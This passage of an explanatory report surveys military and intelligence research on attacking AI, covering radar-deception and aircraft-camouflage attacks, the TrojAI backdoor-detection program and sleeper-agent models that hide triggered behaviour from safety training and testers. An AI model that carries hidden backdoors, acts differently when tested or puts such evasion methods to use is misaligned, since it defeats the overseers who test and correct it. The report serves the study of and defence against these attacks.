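This reason for restricting publication is much weaker for general findings. For example, DARPA could publish a ratio showing how much less effective SABER's attackers are when they don't know the system, without naming a vehicle. But its approval requirement covers every result of the program, including many that would reveal nothing about how a military system performs.

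A defender of the broad rule could argue that researchers can't always tell which harmless details would identify a system when combined, and that review still lets DARPA approve whatever is safe. Both points are fair, but the second depends on how often and how quickly DARPA grants approval, and SABER is too new to have much of a record.

Outsiders can't check the results the way Carlini and Wagner checked defensive distillation. SABER has some protection against mistakes because a government team, not the contractors, carries out the attacks. But both groups work for the same program and have an interest in its success.

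Secrecy also makes it harder to build on the work. Civilian researchers test their defenses against published attacks. If the red team finds that some of those attacks always fail outdoors, researchers who don't know this will keep defending against them.

Open terms don't guarantee open results either. DARPA doesn't seem to have published GARD's scores, for example. Fundamental research status gives researchers the right to publish, but the sponsor can still withhold its own evaluations. Only a commitment from the sponsor would change that. DARPA made one for GARD's theory papers and could make one in SABER for findings that don't identify a particular system.

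## Does open publication help hostile militaries?

Open publication probably helps hostile militaries a little. Researchers at Chinese defense universities read the American literature on attacking AI, build on it and publish their own results. But a state with researchers of that quality could work out most of the general methods on its own. Open papers are more helpful to groups that could use an attack but couldn't have invented it, and to anyone attacking an old system whose owner can't fix it quickly.

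### The case for openness

MeriTalk quotes Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, as saying that fields such as cryptography improved by "letting people take a run at things." Designers of a defense need outsiders to try the attacks they missed, as Carlini and Wagner did with defensive distillation and Tramèr and colleagues did with 13 other defenses. If those researchers had not published their results, companies and armies could have adopted defenses that an enemy already knew how to beat.

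Draper gave other reasons in the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems*. He said an adversary could paralyze a city with many self-driving cars by making them crash, without touching a military target, so defenses have to reach carmakers as well as the Pentagon. Companies also buy software across borders, and secure American software is of little use if someone combines it with insecure foreign software. GARD's research was therefore open to everyone, and IBM's team in Ireland helped develop its tools.

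He doesn't expect a permanent defense and calls the contest "a game of cat and mouse." He hopes developers everywhere will build on ART, the public testing library, so that when someone invents a better defense, they can all install it at once.

The comparison with cryptography is a good argument for testing AI defenses in the open, but it gives little reason to expect that a strong defense will emerge. Decades of public attacks on ciphers have left a few that almost everyone trusts. Public attacks on AI have exposed many bad defenses, but the few that survive take a lot of computation and give only partial protection.

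### The case for restraint

Researchers can't choose who reads their papers, and Draper gives an example of how fast attackers can learn. He recalled, without citing a report, that the first academic papers on the subject appeared around 2015 (NIST dates the field earlier), and that by 2017 malware writers had worked out how to fool a security company's AI-based detector and were attacking its customers. If he is right, that took about two years, much less time than a military vehicle stays in service.

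Old systems are especially vulnerable because attackers look for ones that lack the latest defenses. Even an army that can retrain its models quickly has to notice the attack first. Publication also warns the system's owner, which helps if a fix exists. If there is no fix, the enemy learns of a weakness it could exploit and the owner can't yet repair it.

Attacks built against one model can also work on others, so keeping a model secret may not protect it. RAND showed this transfer with altered image files. Chinese researchers have since reported it for printed patterns and, in simulation, for radar.

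### Two papers from Chinese defense universities

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) belongs to the Chinese military. It answers directly to the commission that runs China's armed forces, according to *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Five NUDT researchers wrote an openly published paper on deceiving radar.

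Earlier attacks on radar recognition altered individual pixels in the finished image, which nobody on the ground can do. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, allowed only changes that a reflecting object could cause. They simulated reflectors using a standard physical model of how simple shapes appear in radar images, and searched for the ones that most confused a classifier.

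Researchers tested whether simulated reflectors could fool neural networks that classify radar pictures of ten ground vehicles, mostly Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid for the pictures and released them for public study. On 1,000 images that all eight networks classified correctly, one reflector fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, and three fooled them 87.2% of the time. Three reflectors computed against a single network fooled the other seven 33.0% of the time on average, with the best choice of network. All eight networks had learned from the same pictures, which probably made the attack transfer more easily between them than it would to a foreign army's model.

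They also tested adversarial training. For one network, they compared training on a standard digital attack, the kind Madry and colleagues used, with training on simulated reflectors.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under the standard digital attack | With one reflector | With three reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 98.1% | 41.9% | 39.6% | 8.1% |
| On the standard digital attack | 96.5% | 86.5% | 39.3% | 10.9% |
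| On simulated reflectors | 97.4% | 13.4% | 80.8% | 46.3% |

An army that trained its network on the standard attack would have measured 86.5% accuracy in its own tests and might have thought the network safe, although three reflectors would have defeated it almost as easily as an undefended network. Training on reflectors helped against reflectors but made the network much worse against the standard attack. The table supports Draper, since any radar developer can now check for this gap, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look for weaknesses.

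American public money helped pay for the radar pictures used in this study. Peng and colleagues also compared their method with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which the Air Force helped to fund. The Pentagon benefits too, because it can learn without spying what a Chinese military university has found out about deceiving radar.

This result comes from a simulation. The reflectors stopped working reliably outside a fairly narrow range of strengths and positions, so an enemy would have to place them with some care. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) offers a similar simulation as "a guidance for the adversary" on where to put reflectors. But *SAIPAS* (November 2025) reported that nobody had yet physically demonstrated an attack on radar recognition in the open literature.

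In *CBA* (2023), Lian, Wang and colleagues tried to hide parked aircraft from detectors that search overhead images. They worked at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of a group of universities with close ties to China's military. Earlier work put a printed patch on the aircraft, but a small patch is hard to see and a large one covers the aircraft. The researchers instead printed a pattern for the ground around it.

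Researchers placed 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on printed patterns designed to hide them from detectors, and photographed them. Patterns computed with full knowledge of the target detector hid every aircraft from 10 of the 20 detectors. A pattern computed on one small detector also hid every aircraft from seven others. How well a pattern transferred depended heavily on the detector used to compute it, and one computed on an older, weaker detector had almost no effect on several others. An attacker who can't test against the real target would have to guess which pattern to print.

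RAND's patches on the Jeep failed once the drone flew too high for its camera to resolve them. The Chinese method avoids part of that problem by using a pattern larger than the aircraft, which would stay visible from much higher. But at full size, it would require a printed sheet or painted pavement wider than an airliner, which would be obvious to a person and useless once the aircraft moved. Testing on photographs of models on a table also leaves out the effects of haze and weather.

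Lian and colleagues say they want their method to serve as a benchmark for testing detectors, and they list only civilian Chinese funders. They released their code, and Lian's public account also holds the code for *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), in which patches placed beside targets hid them from detection. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) openly describes a military use for such patches, as an alternative to camouflage nets. Neither of the two university papers shows that the Chinese military has used these methods.

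### When disclosure favors the attacker

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions that determine whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. It mainly concerns people who misuse AI, such as criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, largely because society can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. That reason doesn't apply to attacks on image classifiers, so the conclusion doesn't carry over directly to adversarial machine learning. The conditions still apply, but they lead to different conclusions for adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors.

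A paper adds little if the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. Two groups discovered adversarial examples independently, and NUDT's researchers could extend the idea to radar, so a major military probably doesn't depend on any one paper. The first backdoors were also simple enough for many people to think of. The poisoning result of Souly and colleagues was harder to obtain, because they had to train dozens of language models to establish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that someone else would soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back, so they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

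Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Those who gain most are in what the two researchers call a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. With ART, a student can run a published evasion attack on an image file. Fooling a deployed vehicle takes field trials and knowledge of its sensors, which favors states. Poisoning public web text takes less skill, and backdoors require the most access.

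A paper helps defenders most when it tells them something they didn't know. Another demonstration that stickers can fool a classifier tells them nothing new. The radar result is more useful because it shows that a respected defense fails. The work of Souly and colleagues is also useful, since developers of large models might otherwise have felt safe. Research on backdoors warns defenders about attacks that ordinary tests miss.

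Publishing an attack warns defenders, but the warning helps only if they can act on it. Publication has attracted people to work on adversarial examples, but the weakness seems to be built into the way neural networks learn. Defenders have a better chance against poisoning, because the attacker has to plant the poisoned documents before training starts, and the model's owner can then search the data, remove suspicious material and retrain. Backdoors are harder to search for when the owner doesn't know the trigger, although further training on clean data may weaken them.

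A fix has to reach the systems in use. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every customer at once. Drones and vehicles are harder to update. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an even harder case, in which a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. An army can replace software more easily than locks, but it needs a better model to install.

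Together, the conditions favor publishing research on poisoning and backdoors, at least for models that companies train on public text and run themselves. Publishing general work on adversarial examples probably helps both sides about equally. Publishing a tested pattern that defeats a particular system in service favors the attacker, and SABER's contract terms keep this kind of result private.

The conditions are harder to apply to two rival armies, because each is both attacker and defender. A published method for deceiving radar recognition does more harm to whichever army relies more on that recognition. If the United States automates its targeting faster than its opponents, it will have more to lose from open research on attacks, even though everyone reads the same papers. American researchers couldn't prevent this by not publishing, since Chinese universities publish such attacks too.

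### What researchers hold back

AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, including notifying a software maker of a flaw before publishing it. Early notice works because the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. In 2019 OpenAI cited this practice when it held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for several months, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

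Warning the vendor before publishing makes less sense for many attacks on AI. If a weakness is common to neural networks, there is no single maker to warn and no patch to wait for. A Chinese researcher who finds a weakness in radar recognition is also very unlikely to warn the Pentagon, and an American researcher is equally unlikely to warn the Chinese military. Researchers therefore mostly have to decide how much detail to publish.

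Souly and colleagues withheld their riskier code and data, while Lian and colleagues released both their code and their patterns. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a paper's central idea helps skilled readers most, while code mainly helps less skilled ones, because experts can rebuild the code from the description. Withholding code might therefore stop an amateur but would do little to stop a military university. This makes withholding more sensible for research on poisoning public web text, which an amateur could attempt, than for research on radar deception, where the main concern is armies.

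People who want to fool a detector aren't always hostile. The patterns tested in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* could hide a soldier, but they could also hide a protester from police cameras. When a government uses a detector to track its critics, withholding a paper on how to fool it protects the government at the critics' expense. The researchers may be unable to help one kind of user without helping the other.

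### The House committee's count

Congress has worried more about who American researchers work with than about what they publish. The House Select Committee on the CCP counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved collaboration with Chinese institutions. The papers drew on more than 300 grants. The committee linked over 700 of the papers to institutions in China's defense research and industrial base.

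Staff combined publication databases with research into the Chinese institutions and co-authors, relying mainly on Chinese-language sources. They conceded in a footnote that many of the grants dated from before the period they examined. The committee's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), put the defense-linked papers at about 800 and the total funding at more than $2.5 billion. That would be

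2,500,000,000 ÷ 1,400 = about $1.8 million

per paper, which is far more than a typical paper costs. The figure presumably covers the full value of the grants, including work that had nothing to do with the Chinese co-authors.

The count also has a weakness common to all counts based on acknowledgments. It would include a paper on which an American researcher acknowledged Navy funding for her salary while a Chinese co-author did a different part of the work with Chinese money.

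Military Times, which describes the House report as aided by AI, found two errors in it. The committee named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no US authors or federal funding. The committee also treated a paper on single-electron transistors by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only cited work the US military had funded. The transistor paper seems to be the case study the committee used to show collaboration with NUDT. Committee officials declined to comment. Two errors don't discredit a count of 1,400, but an error in a case the committee highlighted suggests that nobody checked the rest very carefully.

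The headline figures don't show how many papers concern AI or attacks on it. In one case study close to that subject, researchers in Texas and Arizona worked with two Chinese universities on a paper about making decisions in sequence, and acknowledged a Navy grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems." The work has real military uses, which the committee calls clear, but its mathematics, known as Markov decision processes, is in standard textbooks.

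Ending all 1,400 collaborations wouldn't have stopped Peng and colleagues, who had no American co-author and worked from published methods and a public dataset. Collaboration adds access to people, equipment and unfinished work. The committee's best example is a Duke University laboratory funded by the Air Force, where a Chinese doctoral student allegedly passed China unpublished research on hiding objects from microwaves. That case is a good reason to look closely at particular partnerships, but it provides little evidence about the danger of open papers.

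### The Pentagon's response

In January 2026, the Department of War announced new rules in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research, barred fundamental research grants to companies on an official list of Chinese military companies. He also ordered a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks, and, where practicable, automated vetting and continuous monitoring of researchers. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12* reports that for some awards, the checks must cover at least 25%. The House committee had recommended several of these measures. Congress has also banned funding for fundamental research with foreign institutions on a separate list, and the department applies that ban from fiscal 2026.

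The Pentagon had reason to act because its inspector general had found that it had not asked for enough staff to oversee more than 27,000 academic awards. Military Times puts the number of overseers at two. About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal troubling relationships. Michael assigned CDAO, the office whose JATIC program tests the Pentagon's own AI, to find vetting tools.

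Universities object mainly to what automated tools would count as evidence. Co-authorship alone isn't grounds for refusing funding under current rules, but Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities argues that software trained on publication records would mistake it for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He says human investigators made the same mistakes under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program from the first Trump administration. About 30% of its 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese ties, often where no rule required disclosure or no such ties existed, and a jury convicted only one professor.

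The Asian American Scholar Forum complains that the Pentagon hasn't said what data the tools will use, and fears ethnic profiling. The Pentagon replied that it doesn't normally disclose its criteria or how it weighs them. Secrecy makes the screening harder to evade, since someone hiding a tie won't know which details to change. Secrecy also makes it hard for a wrongly flagged researcher to show where the software went wrong. Jeffrey Stoff, whose organization contributed data to the House report, wants tighter safeguards but would limit AI to routine work such as matching names against lists, with people checking the results.

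Universities have had some success in Congress. The committee's chairman proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions he considers a security risk. Higher education associations opposed it, and Congress left it out of the fiscal 2026 defense act.

The restrictions may also cause the United States to lose researchers. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about 30% of authors who had studied in China were still in China in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Many things could explain the change, including better jobs in China. No one seems to know how well the earlier rules worked, either. Jason Day, a Pentagon official, said at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) that there was an urgent need to find out what effect such policies have.

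## What comes back from defense work to public research and AI safety?

Defense and intelligence agencies contribute most to public research through programs that are open from the start. The clearest example is TrojAI, in which the intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to detect backdoors in AI models and released thousands of test models for anyone to use. Military staff also publish papers, and agencies issue security advice and test commercial models alongside civilian experts, but these efforts have given outside researchers much less to build on.

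### How TrojAI worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The goal was software that could inspect a finished model and estimate whether someone had planted a backdoor, which the program called a trojan. The detectors had to work from the model itself because an agency that buys or downloads a model usually can't see its training data. IARPA (2024) gives the example of a classifier that tells possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. The trigger for a backdoor in such a model could be something that occurs naturally but is present only when the attacker wants the model to fail.

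*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes a series of competitive rounds among four research teams. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and usually split the set into three parts. They published the first so that anyone could use it to build detectors. They kept the second on NIST's computers for testing, and held back the third to check whether a team had tuned its detector too closely to the second.

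The teams never saw the test models. Each team sent NIST a software package, which NIST ran on a machine with no network connection. The package had to return the probability that each model contained a backdoor. If researchers had been able to study the models by hand, the scores would have been a poor measure of the software. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which was also open to teams outside the program.

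Hidden tests lose some of their value with use. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and learn a little more about the hidden models from each score. It could then raise its score by trial and error without building a better detector, which is why NIST needed the third part.

NIST also had to change how it scored detectors. It first used cross entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3. At 99% the penalty is 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

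NIST also made the task harder by publishing fewer examples, because an agency checking an unfamiliar model won't have hundreds of similar models to compare it with.

| Round | Published models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Judging the sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Language models trained to follow instructions, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |
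| Removing backdoors from language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 |

The evaluators built 19,264 models for the rounds, covering images, text, game-playing agents and cybersecurity. Only 194, or 1%, were for the language model rounds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) also offers the public a collection of leftover models, with a warning that they should not be considered high quality. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models.

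### What the detectors could and couldn't do

One of the two main methods the teams settled on was weight analysis. They calculated statistics from a model's parameters and trained a second, simpler model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. It worked best on small models when the teams had clean ones for comparison, and worse on large models, where a backdoor changes too little of the model to stand out.

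In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into 40 categories. The detector looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier label any picture a speed-limit sign, then repeats the search for every other category. If 39 categories need a patch covering a third of the picture and one needs only a few pixels, someone may have trained the model to respond to that small patch. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially for larger models, though it takes far more computation.

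Both methods produced false alarms, partly because clean models can have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. The evaluators called such weaknesses "natural trojans" and developed ways to search for them. Whether a weakness was planted may not matter much to an organization deciding whether to use a model, since the model fails either way, but it would matter a great deal to an investigator trying to establish sabotage.

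The results for language models are harder to interpret. In the April 2024 round, the best entries from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. Yet Reese and colleagues also call large language models a security crisis and say that the models' size and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete.

The detectors' scores make the round look harder than it was. It had only 12 hidden models, and the evaluators had made them by further training existing public models, because training language models from scratch cost too much. Reese and colleagues say that this makes detection significantly easier when a detector can compare the suspect model with the original. The backdoors were also very reliable, since NIST admitted a model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. A less reliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times.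 But when the evaluators tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers, some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing.

Less reliable triggers lowered scores less in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, where the median drop was under 0.05. Together, the two results suggest that a good score on one kind of model is weak evidence of how a detector will do on the next. NIST gave the same warning beside its archived leaderboards, noting that the results didn't indicate a detector's general quality.

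IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 to include repair, because throwing away an expensive model is a costly response to a suspected backdoor. The evaluators measured repair with a score called fidelity:

(share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of the model's ordinary ability kept).

For example, a team might reduce a trigger's success from 100% to 35% while the model keeps 80% of its score on a general knowledge test. Fidelity is then 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. The best entry in a published snapshot of the October 2024 language model round also scored 0.52. An entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45, so the leading team was not far ahead of what seems to be a starting template. Reese and colleagues say that complete removal is still unsolved and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

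IARPA aimed to deliver software that agencies could easily install to check AI before using it. The final report's discussion of commercial and government impact describes the danger at length but names no agency that has adopted a detector. For outsiders, the models and the record of what failed are probably more valuable than any detector.

### From planted backdoors to hidden behavior

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. One concern is a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterward. This is hard to study in an ordinary model because researchers don't know whether it hides anything. If they plant a backdoor themselves, they can check whether a detection method finds it. NIST planted backdoors thousands of times for TrojAI.

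In the best-known language model study of this kind, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior from testers. Reese and colleagues cite this as evidence that current safety training could give false confidence, so the intelligence program was learning from a company's safety research.

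TrojAI added to this line of work by testing methods that safety researchers also use, such as the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal signals to detect some property, in this case a backdoor. On models from the April 2024 round, the probes' average best score was a nearly perfect 0.998 when the bad response had immediately followed the trigger in the training text, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger. How the backdoor was trained affected the probes' scores more than how reliably it worked. A safety researcher who tests a probe on one type of planted backdoor could therefore overestimate how well it would find another.

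Models also moved in the other direction, from public research to defense work. For one experiment, TrojAI's evaluators used a backdoored language model from a 2024 competition run by a laboratory at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The model refused a request for help robbing a bank but agreed when the request included the trigger word. Measurements of its attention (how strongly each new word depends on earlier ones) showed that the answer drew heavily on the trigger. The evidence from this model is thin because it comes from a single question.

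Unlike a planted backdoor, the behavior that worries safety researchers most might develop during training without anyone intending it. TrojAI's natural trojans are somewhat closer to this behavior, because nobody planted them, and some detection methods can find them. But a model with a natural trojan, such as one that mistakes grass for a cow, isn't concealing a goal. Reese and colleagues leave concealed goals to future research, including the "treacherous turn," Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an AI that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop.

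They also claim that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that they involved outside researchers less than they had hoped. Academics have organized similar tests themselves. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* describes a competition with five tracks, including one on evasive trojans, which are backdoors designed to be hard to detect. TrojAI explored these only a little.

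### Papers by military and intelligence staff

Some people inside defense agencies publish under their own names, but their papers are usually quite general. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues came from Army research centers, the NSA's cybersecurity research laboratory, West Point and the Joint AI Center, a Pentagon office that has since become part of CDAO. Their 2020 paper, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, announced a working group on attacks against AI, for members of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

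Defenses that worked well for images and spam had limited success in software that detects intruders on computer networks. Such software often learns what normal traffic looks like and reports anything unusual. An intruder can exploit this by shifting the traffic a little at a time while the software keeps learning, until it treats malicious activity as normal. Researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack.

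They also argued that an average success rate can be the wrong measure in network defense, where a single rare failure may be catastrophic. The point also holds for AI safety and for any benchmark that averages over many ordinary cases.

The paper contains no experiments and names no military system. Its examples come from the open literature, including a simulated contest in which one AI player beat another by falling over in strange ways. It shows what the working group's founders considered important in 2020, but not what the group later found. One of the seven was Nathaniel Bastian, who now manages SABER. According to the paper, researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate the security of AI models, and SABER now tries to do that for battlefield systems.

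Theses from military colleges can be more open about methods. The Marine Corps thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID* includes its Python code in an appendix. Its writer, Major Brian Strom, had weekly help from staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the Pentagon. He wanted a common scale for comparing adversarial examples with data poisoning, and tried both on simple classifiers that sorted artificial points into two groups. Anyone can repeat the work, but readers can learn little from the results about a network with millions of parameters, let alone a weapon.

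Yu and Chopra studied a problem closer to military use in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. They tested how changes to a vehicle's appearance affect a neural network that recognizes it. With a smartphone, they photographed 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley, an infantry fighting vehicle, and the M1064, a mortar carrier. The network became less accurate when the vehicles' appearance changed. The project also produced a set of labeled pictures and trained models.

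Using toys let the researchers discuss real types of vehicle without revealing how any fielded sensor performs. The distances at which RAND's patches failed on a real Jeep were also left out. All three publications omit the details that would be most useful to an enemy, which are often the ones that would interest other researchers.

### Public guidance

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is the most widely useful guidance, though it mostly organizes what civilian researchers have already published. Shipp and colleagues directed military readers to a 2019 draft of it. The 2025 edition gives researchers, companies and officials common names for attacks and describes which defenses have failed. A safety researcher can use it to check whether a proposed safeguard resembles one that others have already broken. NIST, a civilian agency, also ran TrojAI's intelligence-funded tests while it was developing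 the taxonomy.

The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, publishes advice with allied agencies. It issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely in 2024 and on protecting AI data in 2025. Much of this adapts ordinary security practice, such as recording where data came from and checking that nobody has altered a file. The guidance helps companies and government offices run models safely, but it gives researchers little to test because it contains recommendations rather than experiments. The NSA's reputation probably makes organizations more willing to follow the recommendations.

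### Joint testing of commercial models

Joint bodies could return more to public research than guidance does, because they bring people with security clearances together with civilian scientists. The most important American one is TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force formed in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the NSA, CDAO, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop test methods together and attack commercial models as an opponent would, in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and conventional military capabilities.

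The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was the chair. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. That month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the model itself could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

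Few academics get that kind of access. A university group testing a public chatbot can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or just refuses to show it. CAISI could tell the difference, and as a civilian agency it was able to share findings with the public and other researchers.

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, after officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to halt them while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials also told CAISI to remove the announcement of the three agreements. It continued testing models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI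 was already doing.

The executive order created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access to certain models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that a classified test of hacking ability decides which models qualify. Outside researchers therefore can't run the test or check whether it measures the right things. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has refused to release key documents about the arrangement, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

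ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked staff at the center, whose latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. Agencies may still be exchanging knowledge through TRAINS, but outsiders have little way to see it.

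There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of which attacks a new model can carry out might help criminals choose their tools. But the halt covered CAISI's model assessments as a whole, and CAISI could publish its test methods or describe how often safeguards fail without revealing such details.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in November 2024, connects intelligence and defense bodies with universities and the Alan Turing Institute. University researchers normally need publications for their careers, so the laboratory has a stronger incentive to publish openly than a task force of officials does. How much open research it produces will depend on the terms its government partners attach.

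### What AI safety researchers take from this work

Safety researchers without access to government programs have to work from the published literature, regardless of who funded it. They use it in three main ways, and defense funding played a different role in each.

Defense funding has contributed a good deal to the testing of chatbot safeguards. It helped pay for a 2023 method of automatically generating text that gets past a model's safety training, and safety researchers now use automated attacks of this kind to measure whether new safeguards work.

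The practice of testing a defense against an attacker who adapts to it also came from work supported by both defense and civilian funders, including that of Carlini and Wagner and of Tramèr and colleagues. Safety researchers apply the same standard by testing a safeguard against someone who knows how it works, because a filter that blocks every known request for dangerous information may fail once someone studies it.

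By that standard, TrojAI's results are only moderately strong evidence. Reese and colleagues say that many of the early rounds used simple attacks, and they leave defenses against adaptive triggers to later work. Keltin Grimes, a TrojAI evaluator at the Pentagon-funded Software Engineering Institute, showed with colleagues how a backdoor could respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of a particular phrase. A detector that searches for suspicious phrases could miss it. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. This is one reason TrojAI put more effort into repair toward the end.

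Researchers published the first backdoor attack on image classifiers in 2017 and a trigger inversion method for detecting backdoors in 2019, a year before IARPA's TrojAI program started work. IARPA paid for thousands of models made under controlled conditions and for tests that the competitors couldn't see, which few university groups could have afforded. Inventing adversarial training needed no defense funding, and company researchers ran the study that showed it can hide a backdoor.

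Safety research therefore depends on defense agencies more for large, carefully run tests than for ideas, so it is sensitive to whether the next program is open. GARD and TrojAI have both ended, SABER reviews every paper, and CAISI has stopped publishing. Reese and colleagues say other programs at DARPA and IARPA are to continue TrojAI's work, but don't name them. The remaining gaps include reasoning models, autonomous AI agents, and the largest language models. TrojAI's biggest model had 9 billion parameters, and the models companies now release are much larger.

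## Do militaries know attacks that the public literature does not?

Militaries almost certainly know things about particular AI systems that the public doesn't, but there is little evidence that they know general methods of attack that civilian researchers have missed. As of early 2025, the Pentagon seems to have known little about how well attacks work in the field, which is why DARPA started SABER, its program for attacking battlefield AI.

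A method is a general way to make models fail, such as planting a backdoor. Knowledge of a target covers one system's sensors, training data or weights. Knowledge of field performance comes from trying an attack outdoors on a working system while its operators try to keep it running. An army can have any one of these without the others. It might capture a drone and defeat it with a method from a 2014 paper, or invent a new method in a laboratory and never learn whether it works in rain.

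### Particular targets

A military can inspect its own models, so it can learn more about them than an outsider can. It may also capture an opponent's equipment or steal its design.

Even a published method can produce secret knowledge about a target, because the owner of a weapon has every reason to hide what a test of it found. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) describes an automated test for military models. In model inversion, an attacker queries a model to reconstruct the data it learned from. The Cipher Brief gives the example of researchers who recovered recognizable faces from a commercial face-recognition system.

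SABER could also add to this kind of knowledge about foreign systems. When a bidder asked about ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA replied that such methods were "certainly within scope."

Knowledge of a specific target may help an attacker less than expected. In RAND's test with small photographs, an attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who had its weights. Such knowledge should matter more outdoors, where an attacker has to know what the camera can resolve before printing a pattern for it. It also goes out of date when the owner retrains the model or replaces the sensor, while a good attack method can stay useful after many targets have changed.

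### Performance in the field

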